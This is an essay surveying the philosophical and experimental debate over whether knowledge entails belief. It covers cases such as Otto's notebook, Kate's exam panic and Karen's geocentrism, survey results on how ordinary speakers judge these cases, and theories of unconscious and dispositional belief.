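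She argues mainly that the usual objections to attributing a belief to Otto are weaker objections to attributing knowledge to him. Critics of Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook merely causes Otto's beliefs and is not part of them, and that Otto and his notebook are too easily separated to make up one mind. But knowledge depends on things outside the head. A woman who sees a vase on the table knows it is there partly because the light is on. The light is not part of her mind, and someone could switch it off at any moment, but while it is on, she knows the vase is there.

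This step is probably the weakest. The light helps the woman know by causing her to see the vase and take it to be there. Nothing in Otto corresponds to that before he opens the notebook. So the example shows that knowledge needs outside conditions *in addition* to some inner state, whereas Farkas needs to show that an outside condition can replace the inner state. She replies that insisting on the inner state is just insisting on belief under another name. That may be so, but the example of the light still gives no reason to stop insisting on it. The evidence from everyday talk doesn't settle the matter either. Farkas admits that we may be speaking loosely, and someone who has lost her phone will often say that she doesn't know any of her friends' numbers.

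She considers two other objections. One is that if Otto knows what is in his notebook, then anyone with an internet connection knows what is on billions of web pages. Clark and Chalmers had answered the same worry about belief by pointing out that Otto relies on the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, accepts what it contains automatically, and once consciously accepted each entry. Few people treat the whole internet this way. The requirement of past conscious acceptance is probably too strong, though, since people have many ordinary beliefs they never consciously accepted.

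The other objection is that Otto might have written "54th Street" by mistake. He would then rely on the wrong address exactly as he now relies on the right one. He could not know the wrong address, since it is false, so the obvious word for his attitude is "belief". If he believes the wrong address, he presumably believes the right one too. Williamson's quiz contestants, Kerry and Terry, raise the same difficulty about cases like Kate's. Farkas answers that Hungarian has an expression for Otto's state, *rosszul tudja*, literally "he knows it badly", and that it would take a further argument to show that this state is belief. The expression does show that speakers can describe the mistake without using a word for belief, but not that the state they describe is something else.

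Farkas makes a limited claim. Someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto believes the address will not see him as a counterexample, and someone who is sure that knowledge requires belief could reverse her argument and conclude that, since Otto knows the address, he must believe it. His case counts against the entailment thesis only for those who think that knowledge can extend into the notebook but belief stays in the head.

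### Being aware of a fact before believing it

Jean, Kate and Otto all have information that is out of mind. Silva (2019), in *Beliefless Knowing*, looked for knowledge without belief in people who have the fact in full view. One of his examples is a student who learned many falsehoods at a bad college, and who now believes what an instructor teaches her only once she has satisfied herself that she is in a position to know it. An instructor hands out a list of sentences which she knows to come from an extremely reliable source. It includes these two:

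- Tezpur is in Assam, not in Mizoram.
- Either Tezpur is in Mizoram or Tezpur is not near Oman.

She correctly deduces that Tezpur is not near Oman. Then she applies her policy, finds that the conclusion passes, and comes to believe it. Silva's argument concerns the moment in between:

1. After the deduction and before she applies her policy, she is aware that Tezpur is not near Oman.
2. At that point she does not yet believe it.
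3. Anyone who is aware that something is so knows that it is so.
4. Therefore, she knows something that she does not believe.

Silva supported step 3 by pointing out that "I am aware that p, but I don't know that p" sounds contradictory, and that whatever explains why a person is aware of a fact also explains why she knows it. For example, if she is aware that a dog is nearby because she sees it, she also knows that it is nearby because she sees it.

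Silva has since abandoned step 3, and in a note added to the abstract of his own article he now calls it a false assumption. In *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge* (Silva 2023) he still holds that a person can be aware of a fact without believing it, but he now holds that knowing requires believing. Knowledge is then one kind of awareness. He has reasons for this view that don't depend on cases of missing belief. Suppose a logician has expertly proved a theorem, and people he has every reason to trust then give him strong but misleading evidence that he made a mistake. He can't stop believing the theorem. Silva thinks the logician is still aware that the theorem is true but no longer knows it, because he no longer has sufficient reason to believe it.

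The change of mind also bears on the arguments for the entailment thesis. If "I am aware of it, but I don't know it" can sound contradictory without being so, then perhaps "He knows it, but he doesn't believe it" can too, which would weaken Stanley's argument from such sentences. Silva still holds, however, that knowledge requires awareness, partly because it sounds wrong to say that a woman knows a man has arrived but isn't aware that he has. It also sounds wrong to say that Kate, with her mind blank, is aware that Elizabeth died in 1603. Silva does not think awareness requires attention, so he could say that she is still aware of it. But anyone who finds that hard to accept has a new reason to doubt that she knows it.

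Steps 1 and 2 are also questionable. The student has accepted the premises and seen what follows from them, and it is hard to imagine her refusing to bet on the conclusion while she consults her policy. If she would bet on it, she may already believe it. Silva's later book has a more persuasive example, in which someone deduces a result and, knowing that she sometimes makes mistakes, checks her work three times before believing it. But the more seriously she takes the possibility of a mistake, the more natural it is to say that she knew the result only after she finished checking.

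Ambardekar's attempt to repair Radford's case meets a similar difficulty. Saraswati is taking a history exam. None of her textbooks gave the year of Elizabeth's death, but one said that Elizabeth died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and another said that Samuel de Champlain sailed there the year before a treaty of 1604. Saraswati remembers that a statue of Champlain in Quebec has the word "Père" on it, and she sees that if he was the Father of New France, the answer must be 1603. She is cautious, so she suspends judgement about whether he was, and therefore about the date. With a minute left, she writes "1603" as more likely than not. Afterwards she hurries to a library, and she believes the answer only when twelve books have confirmed it.

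Rose and Schaffer's reply to Kate's case doesn't apply to Saraswati's. Saraswati has no memory of the date that panic could be masking, and her conscious reasoning explains why she wrote what she did. Ambardekar says that her evidence is only just enough for knowledge, and that she knows the date while neither believing nor disbelieving it. But someone can have enough evidence to know something without knowing it. A detective may have all the clues she needs and still not know who the murderer is, because she hasn't drawn the conclusion. Saraswati has considered the conclusion and deliberately held back from accepting it, which makes it harder, if anything, to say that she knows.

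It is also not quite certain that Saraswati lacks belief, since she thinks 1603 is more likely than not to be the right date. Baumann (2019) argues in *Knowledge Requires Belief* that belief as such and the belief that knowledge requires are different notions. They often call for different degrees of conviction, so a person can have one without the other. If that is right, Saraswati might believe the date by one standard and not by the other, and whether knowledge entails belief depends on which notion we mean.

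## What do ordinary speakers say about knowing without believing?

Radford and his critics agreed that how to judge the case of Jean, the hesitant quiz contestant, depended largely on what English speakers would say about it, but philosophers didn't survey speakers for some forty years, until around 2010. The results have favoured each side in turn, depending mostly on how the researchers asked about belief.

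### Five stories

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered passers-by on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question about it. Thirty people said whether Kate, who panics in her history exam, knew that Elizabeth died in 1603. Two other groups of thirty said whether she believed it or whether she thought it, respectively.

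They asked the same questions about Juliet, the professor who is prejudiced against athletes, and Tim, the husband who won't admit that his wife is unfaithful. They also used two other stories. In one, Ben has read an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. The next morning he is enjoying an album in the car, misses the turning he had planned to take, and drives on towards the bridge. In the other, Jamie has just watched part of a horror film in which aliens hatch inside taps and fly out when someone turns on the water. She says the film is unrealistic, but when her friend goes to pour a glass of water, she shouts, "No! Don't do it!"

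| Story | What the person might know | "Know" | "Believe" | "Think" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% | 77% |
| Tim | His wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Ben | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% | 39% (pooled) |
| Juliet | Her athletes are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% | 39% (pooled) |
| Jamie | Only water will come out of the tap | 83% | 30% | 39% (pooled) |
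| All five | | 77% | 41% | 54% |
| Control: Kate writes "1613" | (false) | – | 27% | – |
| Control: a man watches a tree fall | The tree fell | 90% | Nearly all | – |
| Control: a woman's payment goes missing in the post | She will get a late charge | Almost none | 0% | – |

(The pooled figure combines the answers about Ben, Juliet and Jamie.)

The last two controls show that people will say yes to both questions, or no to both, when the story clearly calls for it. The falling tree also helps rule out one simple explanation of the gap, which is that people avoid "believes" when "knows" would be more informative, just as they avoid saying that Bill ate some of the cake when he ate all of it. If that were the explanation, people should have hesitated to say that the man believes the tree fell, and they did not.

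Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel make the same point with the version in which Kate writes "1613". Nobody can know that Elizabeth died in 1613, so "knows" can't be the better word here, yet few people said Kate believed it. This control is less convincing because Kate had studied the right date. Someone who thinks her memory gives her the belief that it was 1603 has no reason to think she believes it was 1613.

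Thirty people is a small group. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a random sample of thirty is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30),

which is about 18 percentage points when p is one half and 12 points when p is 87%. For the gap between two such groups, the margin is between 20 and 25 points. Kate's gap of 50 points, Jamie's of 53 and Juliet's of 40 are well outside it. Ben's gap of 17 and Tim's of 20 could be chance. (Passers-by who want a candy bar are not a random sample of English speakers, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

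The answers about what Kate "thinks" are hard for Radford's side to explain. "Think" is the usual English word for what philosophers call belief, and 77% said that she thought Elizabeth died in 1603, much closer to the figure for knowledge than for belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "think" to mean "guess" or "suspect", which is plausible when someone writes down an answer without any confidence in it. When Mark Phelan repeated the survey about Kate, he got similar results except that only 50% said yes to "think". For Ben, Juliet and Jamie, the figures for "think" and "believe" were similar (39% and 34%), so the gap between knowledge and belief in those stories does not depend on which of the two verbs is used.

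Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked forty people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing that it is true, and twenty-one said yes. They put little weight on this result, partly because people without philosophical training sometimes also deny that knowledge requires truth. They wanted their surveys to show that Radford's reaction to his own case was not unusual, so that defenders of the entailment thesis would have to argue for it. They did not expect any of the surveys to settle the dispute.

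### Asking the same person both questions

A gap between two groups limits how many people could separate knowledge from belief, though it does not show directly that any one person does. If the groups are alike, 87% of people would say that Kate knew the date and only 37% would say that she believed it. So between 50% (87 minus 37) and 63% (100 minus 37) would say that she knew it without saying that she believed it.

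Rose and Schaffer, who defend the entailment thesis, checked this by asking the same 35 people both questions. Eighteen of them (51%) said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it. The order of the questions made no detectable difference.

They also tested whether people were describing things from Kate's point of view, as we do when we say, "The medievals knew that the earth was flat." When they asked another group whether Kate "actually" knew and "actually" believed, half still said that she knew without believing. When they asked a third group whether Kate *thought* that she knew and *thought* that she believed, only 24% said that she thought she knew but didn't think she believed, and most said no to both. So people who say that Kate knew without believing seem to be giving their own view rather than hers.

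This was bad news for the thesis, but Rose and Schaffer had another explanation. Everyone agrees that Kate has no conscious thought that the year was 1603, and perhaps many people took the question to be about that. They give a simple calculation, which assumes that:

1. Half of the respondents take "believe" in the occurrent sense and half in the dispositional sense.
2. Nobody thinks that Kate has the occurrent belief.
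3. People credit her with the dispositional belief if and only if they credit her with knowledge.

Then half of the 87% who would say she knew the date, or about 44%, should say she believed it. The actual figure was 37%, well within the margin of error.

Rose and Schaffer acknowledge that real respondents are never so uniform. A more serious problem is that the same assumptions predict 33% for Ben and 43% for Tim, but the actual figures were 50% and 67%. To get those figures, about three quarters of the respondents would have to take "believe" in the dispositional sense. In an earlier draft, Rose and Schaffer suggest that this might be so for Ben because his story says little about how he feels, whereas Kate's and Jamie's stories emphasize panic and fright, which may draw attention to what they are thinking at that moment. This suggestion is reasonable, but if the proportion can differ from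 story to story, the model can fit any result in which fewer people ascribe belief than knowledge. The fit for Kate is therefore weak evidence, and the explanation needs an independent test.

### A student who slept through the exam

Rose and Schaffer ran such tests by trying to make people read "believe" in the dispositional sense. In one version, they asked whether Kate still believed the date, and explained in brackets that she would count as believing it if it was still in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. In another, they kept the question unchanged but added a second student, Dave, who studied with Kate, slept through his alarm, and is still asleep during the exam. Before asking about Kate's belief, they asked whether Dave, despite being asleep, believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said he did.

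| Version of Kate's story | People | Knows and believes | Knows only | Believes only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 35 | 29% | 51% | 11% | 9% |
| "Actually" knows and believes | 32 | 13% | 50% | 6% | 31% |
| Belief explained in brackets | 46 | 61% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| With a sleeping student | 53 | 47% | 19% | 11% | 23% |

Jamie's story gave similar results. With the explanation in brackets, 63% said that she both knew and believed that only water would come out. When the story included a friend who had fallen asleep during the film, 54% did.

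The explanation in brackets is the less persuasive test, because it comes close to an instruction to count holding information in mind as believing it. Someone who rejects that view could still answer yes by using the word as instructed. (Joshua Knobe raised a similar worry with Rose and Schaffer.) With a third wording, "Is Kate disposed to believe that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603?", 55% ascribed both knowledge and belief, but a person can be disposed to believe something without believing it yet.

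The sleeping student is a better test, because the question about Kate uses the ordinary word without explaining it. Adding him cut the proportion who said that Kate knew without believing from 51% to 19%, too large a drop to be due to chance. But the proportion who said that she neither knew nor believed rose from 9% to 23%, so the change may have come partly from people becoming less willing to say that she knew the date. Perhaps Kate's panic seems more like a loss of knowledge when she is compared with someone who has merely overslept, though with groups this small the increase could also be due to chance.

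About a fifth of people still ascribed knowledge without belief in each of these versions. Rose and Schaffer suspect that this is mainly noise, since other minority answers were about as common. It could also be a real difference of opinion, and the surveys are too small to distinguish the two explanations.

### Does it matter that Juliet is prejudiced?

The example of sleeping students would not help with Juliet, because her conflict is lasting, whereas Kate's trouble is a momentary block. Rose and Schaffer asked 42 people whether Juliet knew that her athletes were equally capable and whether she believed it, and 62% said that she knew it but did not believe it. Rose and Schaffer suspected that disapproval of Juliet was affecting the answers. In 2003 Joshua Knobe had shown that whether people call a side effect intentional depends partly on whether it is good or bad. James Beebe and Wesley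 Buckwalter later found that people are also more willing to say that someone knows something when that person's behaviour is bad.

Rose and Schaffer therefore wrote a morally neutral story, in which Juliet is only absent-minded. She has thought all morning that it is Saturday, because her phone went through the washing machine and shows the wrong day. It is actually Wednesday, and she drives to work and teaches her Wednesday class as usual. Of the 43 people who read the story, only 28% said that she knew without believing. The most common answer, at 37%, was that she neither knew nor believed.

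This comparison is doubtful because the new story changes much more than the moral element. The prejudiced Juliet sincerely affirms something true, and has good evidence for it, but acts as if it were false. The absent-minded Juliet consciously accepts something false because of what her phone shows, but doesn't act as if it were true. She is more like Tim, as Rose and Schaffer note in their own draft. A fairer test would keep the structure of the original story. Suppose Juliet has checked her new watch several times and tells everyone that it keeps perfect time, but still rushes out every morning as if it were slow. If people said that she knew but did not believe that her watch was accurate, disapproval could not be the reason.

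Beebe's later work makes the moral explanation harder to accept. He found in 2013 that people also ascribe *belief* more readily to someone who brings about a bad side effect. If Juliet's prejudice had the same effect, it should have raised the figures for both belief and knowledge. But fewer people ascribed the relevant belief to the prejudiced Juliet (19%) than to the absent-minded one (over a third). Beebe's respondents were also more confident in ascribing knowledge than belief, even when he asked about dispositional belief.

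Rose and Schaffer leave open whether moral disapproval merely biases people's judgements about Juliet or is part of how the concepts properly work. If it is merely a bias, we can discount those judgements. Otherwise, her case may be a real counterexample, of a different type from Radford's.

### God, a dog, a cash register and two astronomies

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, looked for cases that the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief could not explain. They asked about God, a cash register, a border collie and a physics student.

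Cassie, a collie, barks four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is, and nine times for 4 + 5. Of the people who answered both whether Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether she believes it, 28% said that she knows it but does not believe it. Nothing blocks Cassie's access to the information, and the question isn't about any particular moment, so it is harder to see why people would consider only her conscious thoughts. Her case is also a problem for the capacity-tendency account, which says that belief requires both the capacity to use the information and a consistent tendency to use it. Cassie seems to have both, since she barks the right number of times whenever anyone asks.

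The student, Karen, was schooled at home by her parents, who taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she accepts this. Her physics class teaches that the earth goes round the sun. In the exam she marks that statement "true" and scores 100%, although she still holds that it is false. In this case, 46% of respondents said that Karen knows that the earth goes round the sun but does not believe it. Of those who said that she knows it, 85% denied that she believes it.

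Murray and colleagues explain these results with what they call the *conviction account*, according to which belief requires mental assent and knowledge does not. Karen has learned the right answer but does not assent to it, and a dog probably doesn't assent to anything.

None of the cases is ideal. Karen's story makes it explicit that she rejects the claim, so people who say she "knows" it may mean that she knows what the textbook says, or which answer will get the mark. (Lehrer granted that Radford's contestant knew the correct answer in a similarly limited sense.) The wording may also suggest religious belief, and some respondents may have reasoned that everybody knows the earth goes round the sun. "God believes that 2 + 2 = 4" sounds as if He might be unsure, so people could reject it for the same reason that they reject "Bill ate some of the cake" when he ate all of it. Cassie's case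 is harder to explain away like this, but when other researchers repeated it, only 16% of respondents said that she knew without believing.

### Thin and thick belief

Those researchers were Buckwalter and colleagues, who accept the results but still defend the entailment thesis. They think that people have two notions of belief. To have a *thin belief* is just to represent something as true and store it as information. A *thick belief* adds something, such as feeling, explicit endorsement, or a readiness to promote what one believes. Michael, for example, is a politician who gives eloquent speeches about helping the poor and can recite all the reasons for it. On the day of a crucial vote on aid, he does nothing to support it, though doing so would require almost no sacrifice. It is natural to say that on some level he believes the aid matters and on another he doesn't. Buckwalter and colleagues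 hold that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that people who denied that Karen and Cassie had beliefs were thinking of thick belief.

They tested this in two ways, with over 300 people for each story. In the first, they thickened the belief by adding an endorsement, so that Karen tells her friends she can't deny the evidence that the earth revolves around the sun, and Cassie barks the answers to help other dogs. In the second, they kept the original story but tested for thin belief by asking whether Karen or Cassie "at least on some level" *thinks* that the claim is true. They would count the thesis as vindicated if no more than about 15% of people ascribed knowledge without thin belief, because previous studies found that between 10% and 20% of people ascribe knowledge even of things that are false.

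| Version | Knows | Believes or thinks | Knows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen, original | 45% | 11% | 37% |
| Karen endorses the claim | 82% | 61% | 29% |
| Karen, "on some level" thinks | 47% | 66% | 12% |
| Karen, "on some level" knows and thinks | 80% | 81% | 8% |
| Cassie, original | 48% | 48% | 16% |
| Cassie helps other dogs | 67% | 66% | 16% |
| Cassie, "on some level" thinks | 49% | 70% | 8% |

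They also asked 102 people about God. The figures for knowing and for thinking "on some level" that 2 + 2 = 4 were both 61%, and 7% ascribed only knowledge. (Most of those who did not themselves believe in God said no to both questions.)

Adding an endorsement to the story does little to show that there are two notions of belief. When Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, she seems to have changed her mind, so any theory would predict that people will be readier to say she believes the claim. Buckwalter and colleagues concede that this result alone would not require a new notion of belief. The stronger evidence is that people are also readier to attribute belief when the story stays the same and only the question changes.

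But the phrase "at least on some level" may explain much of this result. When Buckwalter and colleagues added it to the question about knowledge too (fourth row of the table), the proportion who said that Karen knows rose from 47% to 80%. So the phrase seems to make people more willing to say yes, whether they are asked about knowledge or belief. That fits the idea that it lowers the standard for belief at least as well as the idea that it picks out a separate kind of belief. Few people ascribed only knowledge in that version, which still gives the thesis some support, but the support would be stronger if so many people hadn't said yes to both questions, leaving few to give a mixed answer.

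Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether the phrase leads people to say yes in every case. They described Sloan, who has never attended his astronomy class and picks the right value for the gravitational constant at random from five options. Only 28% of participants said that on some level he thinks it is right, not significantly more than the 23% who said he believes it. So thin belief, as people understand it, requires more than a random guess. Kate's answer was not random, though, and in her case "thinks" could still mean something like "suspects".

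Buckwalter and colleagues left out the cash register because, they say, it raises deep questions about what it takes to have a mind, and it is unclear what people mean when they ascribe mental states to machines. Someone who says that a cash register "knows" the price of milk may be speaking no more literally than someone who says that her car "hates" cold mornings. This caution is reasonable, but it also leaves a hard case for their theory unexamined. A cash register stores prices and uses them to work out totals, so if storing something as information were enough for thin belief, the register would have thin beliefs. Buckwalter and colleagues also suggest that it is much less unusual to say that a very simple computer "on some level thinks" something than to say that it believes it. If they are right, people's readiness to agree that a thing thinks something "on some level" may be weak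 evidence that it has a belief.

### Korean speakers, and which comes first

All these surveys were in English. *Does Knowledge Entail Belief?* (Park 2019) reported an experiment with Korean speakers and the first evidence that knowledge does not entail belief in Korean. Park also drew on primatology, biology and psychology, and concluded that the entailment thesis is false. *Knowledge and belief in Korean* (Turri and Park 2022) then reported that the two main American findings hold for Koreans too. Turri also co-wrote the defence of thin belief, but the two positions are compatible, because knowledge could require thin belief without requiring thick belief.

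The Korean results make it less likely that the gap comes from a quirk of the English verb "believe", though several languages could share the same quirk. In many languages, people use the ordinary word for believing to profess faith. If Korean is like this, Korean speakers might also hesitate to use the word for someone who has merely stored a date in memory.

In 2021, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, including Buckwalter, Turri and Knobe, argued that our ability to recognise what others know is more basic than our ability to recognise what they believe. This might explain why people so readily ascribe knowledge without belief. Monkeys and apes, for example, keep track of what others have seen, but they often fail to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Critics have replied that apes and infants do seem to anticipate such behaviour in some experiments. They also doubt that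 the animals recognise knowledge, since the animals may recognise only that another animal has seen something.

If the proposal is right, people don't need to decide that Kate believes the date before deciding that she knows it. However, this would not show that she could know it without believing it. Similarly, a child can learn to recognise dogs before learning what an animal is, but every dog is still an animal. Buckwalter and colleagues had already observed that their version of the thesis is compatible with either judgement coming first.

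### What can surveys show about knowledge itself?

Showing that people do not accept the entailment thesis does not show that it is false. People used to call whales fish, and they were wrong. If we have to investigate the nature of knowledge as we investigated whales, then most people could be wrong about what knowledge requires. Philosophers already discount some of what people say about knowledge. When 10% to 20% of respondents say that someone knows something false, hardly anyone concludes that falsehoods can be known.

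The surveys are a stronger objection to philosophers who defend the thesis by saying that it is obvious, or that denying it sounds contradictory. These defences rely on judgements about cases and sentences, and it would be arbitrary to count only the judgements of people who have studied epistemology. Rose and Schaffer also take the thesis to follow from the meanings of "know" and "believe". If it does, an explanation is needed for why half of a group of competent speakers reject what it implies about Kate. They offer one, and the case of the sleeping student is fairly good evidence that it is at least partly right.

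Percentages cannot prove or refute the thesis, though. A single counterexample would refute it, even if only a fifth of people judged that case correctly. And even if 95% of people said that Kate believes the date, they might all be using "believe" in a weaker sense than the one in dispute.

Surveys also cannot show whether having the date in memory is enough for Kate to believe it, because that depends on what a belief is and not only on how people use the word.

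## Do we believe things while we are not thinking of them?

Anyone who says that Kate believed the date while her mind was blank assumes that a person can have a belief without being conscious of it. Earlier philosophers usually started from conscious believing. Locke and Newman took it to be a mental act of assenting to a proposition, and Hume thought it consisted in how forcefully the proposition strikes us. H. H. Price pointed out in his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis* (Gifford Archives) that even on these views the word "believe" must often describe something more lasting. Price had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, but he had not been thinking of it all that time. If believing required constant conscious thought, he would have lost most of his beliefs whenever he fell asleep.

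Both sides accept that we can properly say a sleeping woman believes Rome was founded in 753 BC. They disagree about whether she is in a state of believing it while she sleeps, or whether we are only describing what happens when she is awake.

### Crane: no belief is conscious

Crane, in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, holds that the sleeper really does believe it, and that no belief is ever conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

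1. Beliefs persist when a person thinks about something else or falls asleep.
2. A conscious episode ends when she thinks about something else or falls asleep.
3. Therefore, no conscious episode is a belief.

The first premise rests on the role of beliefs in guiding later action. A woman who notices in the morning that the milk has run out can go to the shop for that reason in the evening only if she has continued to take it to be true in the meantime. A creature that took things to be true only while it perceived them would have to relearn every fact about its surroundings each time it needed it.

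Crane allows that people have conscious thoughts in which they accept something, which he calls judgements. He thinks a judgement can either form a belief, much as a decision forms an intention, or reveal one the person already has. He says that when we call a belief conscious, the episode of thinking about it is what is really conscious.

Stratman (2022), in *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, also argues that there are no occurrent beliefs, based on the difference between states and events. Alex's being five feet tall is a state, and it is wholly present at every moment that she is that height. A conscious episode unfolds over time, as a football match does. If beliefs are states and conscious episodes are events, no belief can be a conscious episode.

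But some beliefs don't last. A person might consciously accept a thought, act on it, and then change her mind or forget it. Pitt (2016), in *Conscious Belief*, asks why this should not count as a temporary conscious belief. Stratman answers that a belief only has to be *able* to last. Price's lecture supports this answer. Sealing wax is sticky for perhaps ten seconds after it leaves the flame, but its stickiness is still a disposition. A motorist who mistakes a mirage for a pool of water may also have a dispositional belief for only a second or two. So short-lived beliefs are compatible with Crane's view, but they don't show that he is right, because someone who thinks the motorist's conscious acceptance is itself a belief will deny that all beliefs are states.

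### Pitt: the silent singer

Pitt agrees with Crane that to believe something is to take it to be the case, but he thinks that people do this only while they are conscious. We can truly say that a sleeping woman sings well, meaning that she is good at it when she sings, not that she is singing now. Similarly, when we say that the sleeper believes that Viktor Orbán wants to rule the world, Pitt thinks we mean roughly that she consciously accepts this when she considers it. While she sleeps, she has only a disposition to believe it. He also compares her with a computer said to have photographs on its hard drive. The drive contains no actual photographs, only something that enables the computer to produce them on a screen.

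This shows that Crane cannot establish his first premise just by pointing out that we credit sleepers with beliefs. The premise could still be true, since plenty of what we say about sleepers, such as that they are diabetic, is literally true of them while they sleep. There is also some reason to doubt the comparison with singing. "She sings well, but she isn't singing now" sounds natural, while "She believes that Orbán wants to rule the world, but she isn't believing it now" sounds very odd. Pitt could blame English grammar for this, since "believe", like "know" and "own", hardly ever takes the "-ing" form, even when we are talking about someone who is thinking about Orbán at that moment.

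Pitt's other argument is about what gives a thought its content. Some philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends on what it is like to think it, and Crane seems sympathetic to this. But there is nothing it is like to have a belief that one is not conscious of. Pitt concludes that Crane must give up one of three claims:

- The content of a conscious thought depends on what it is like to think it.
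- A belief can have the same content as a conscious thought.
- Beliefs are unconscious dispositional states.

Pitt would give up the third claim. The argument has no force against someone who rejects the first, for instance because she thinks a thought's causal connections with Orbán are what make it about him.

### Coleman, and the two senses of "believe"

Coleman (2022), in *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief*, rejects both Crane's position and Pitt's. Both conflict with our ordinary assumption that a belief can come to mind and later slip out of it. On Crane's view the belief itself never becomes conscious, and on Pitt's view whatever remains once it has slipped out of mind is no longer a belief.

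Against Crane, Coleman argues that a state can be conscious without being an event. A pain may last an hour, and arguably all of it is present at each moment. Accepting something can also extend over time, as when a company endorses a sports team for years. A belief might similarly be a lasting commitment to a proposition, conscious at some times and unconscious at others.

Coleman argues against Pitt, in the spirit of Freud, that beliefs affect what we do while we are unaware of them. In an example from D. H. Mellor, a man absorbed in conversation crosses a busy town guided by his beliefs about the flow of traffic. If he had only the potential to believe something about the traffic, it would be hard to see why that should affect where he steps now. Coleman concludes that the man has an actual belief that he is not conscious of.

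Coleman accepts that if the content of a thought depends on its felt quality, unconscious beliefs must also have felt qualities, though nobody is aware of these qualities. In a companion article, *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, Coleman likens them to the colours on a reel of film, which are there even when the projector is off. Many philosophers think that felt qualities have to be conscious, but Coleman complains that most of them assert this without argument.

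Coleman's criticism of Crane seems right. Crane's premises show that an *episode* of thinking is not a belief, but they don't rule out that the belief itself could be conscious for a while. The argument against Pitt is less complete. The man in traffic is awake and his belief affects his steps, whereas the sleeper's belief about Rome affects nothing. Pitt could therefore grant that some beliefs have effects without being conscious and still say that the sleeper has only a disposition to believe.

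Perhaps "believe" has two senses, as Price notes that "fear" does. We can say that a man fears adders when there are none nearby, and that he feels fear when he meets one. On the older view of belief that Price describes, "believe" works in the same way, and the conscious sense is the basic one, since the lasting disposition is a disposition to believe things consciously. Crane objects that using one word for both is misleading, because one stops existing when we fall asleep and the other does not. But the same is true of fear, and using one word for both doesn't seem to confuse anyone.

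So it may be largely a matter of words whether we call a conscious judgement a belief. It is not a matter of words whether the sleeper is in any state that represents Rome as having been founded in 753 BC. Crane and Pitt really do disagree about that. (There are positions between theirs. Overgaard and Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgement. This ties belief to consciousness, but the sleeper can meet the condition without judging anything.)

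### What the sleeper knows

A surgeon still knows where the appendix is while she is asleep. If Crane is right, she also keeps her belief about where it is, so her case is consistent with the thesis that knowing requires believing. But his view does not establish the thesis. In an early draft of his article on acting contrary to our professed beliefs, Schwitzgebel suggests, like Crane, that no belief is occurrent, but also that people can know things without believing them.

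If Pitt is right and the surgeon literally knows this while she sleeps, then she is a counterexample to the thesis, and so is everyone else. Even people who are awake are thinking about very little of what they know. Pitt does not discuss knowledge, but there are two replies that someone with his view could make:

- The surgeon's knowledge is like her singing, so that strictly speaking she does not know where the appendix is until she wakes up and thinks about it. This saves the thesis, but it implies that people literally know almost nothing at any given moment.
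- The thesis should say only that anyone who knows something is disposed to believe it. Even Kate might satisfy this weaker claim, if her panic merely masked the disposition.

Neither reply appeals to someone who wants to defend the original thesis, so she has a reason to prefer Crane's or Coleman's view of the sleeper.

Stratman argues in the other direction, from knowledge to belief. He argues that a person's knowledge must be able to last, and that her knowledge that grass is green is the same mental state as her belief that it is green, so the belief must be able to last too. A simpler version would be that the sleeper knows that grass is green, and knowing requires believing, so she believes it. Both versions may persuade people who already accept the entailment thesis, but they don't support the thesis itself. Someone who agrees with Radford about his quiz contestant would reject a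 premise of each.

If "believe" has two senses, the thesis that knowledge requires belief is false of conscious belief but may be true of dispositional belief, the sense in which Rose and Schaffer defend it. Coleman's view also allows the thesis to be true. But it then matters how many dispositional or unconscious beliefs people have, because the thesis requires a belief for everything they know.

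### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Suppose the sleeper does believe that Rome was founded in 753 BC, because she learned it at school and has it in memory. It is less clear that she believes Rome was founded before the bicycle was invented, because she has never considered the question.

In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person only has to retrieve from memory, from mere dispositions to believe. In one of his examples of a mere disposition, a person is talking too loudly in a noisy room. He would believe this immediately if the question came up, but he has been busy with the conversation and does not believe it yet. Audi takes a similar view of propositions that people have never thought about but would accept at once, such as that 98.124 is larger than 98.

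The example of the loud talker shows that we cannot find out what someone already believes just by considering whether she would immediately say yes if asked. The question may prompt her to notice something, or even make the answer true. If a visitor asked a woman reading alone whether anyone was speaking to her, she would immediately say yes. Until then she believed, correctly, that nobody was.

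Coleman uses Audi's distinction to limit the number of unconscious beliefs. He says that before the matter came up, he had never believed that Barack Obama has two lungs, though he was ready to believe it. Even Pitt, who thinks that sleepers have only dispositions to believe, distinguishes what a person has already accepted from what she has never considered. If she has accepted something, our evidence that she would accept it again comes from her own past, not just from what people in general would say. Pitt allows that she might therefore believe it in a stronger sense while asleep.

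### The problem of tacit belief

Suppose Ines has never compared 4,871 with 12. It is still natural to say she already believes that 4,871 is greater. If she hears that a stadium has 4,871 seats and that twelve people turned up, she will expect to find a seat, and she won't feel that she has learned anything about numbers. But she can't have stored every comparison like this one, because there are infinitely many.

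One solution is that people believe more than they have stored. In 1978 Hartry Field suggested that a person has a core of explicitly represented beliefs and also believes their obvious consequences. Mark Crimmins proposed in 1992 that someone has a tacit belief if, for practical purposes, it is as if she had stored it explicitly. Both accounts imply that Ines already believes that 4,871 is greater than 12, while Audi's distinction suggests that she is only disposed to believe it.

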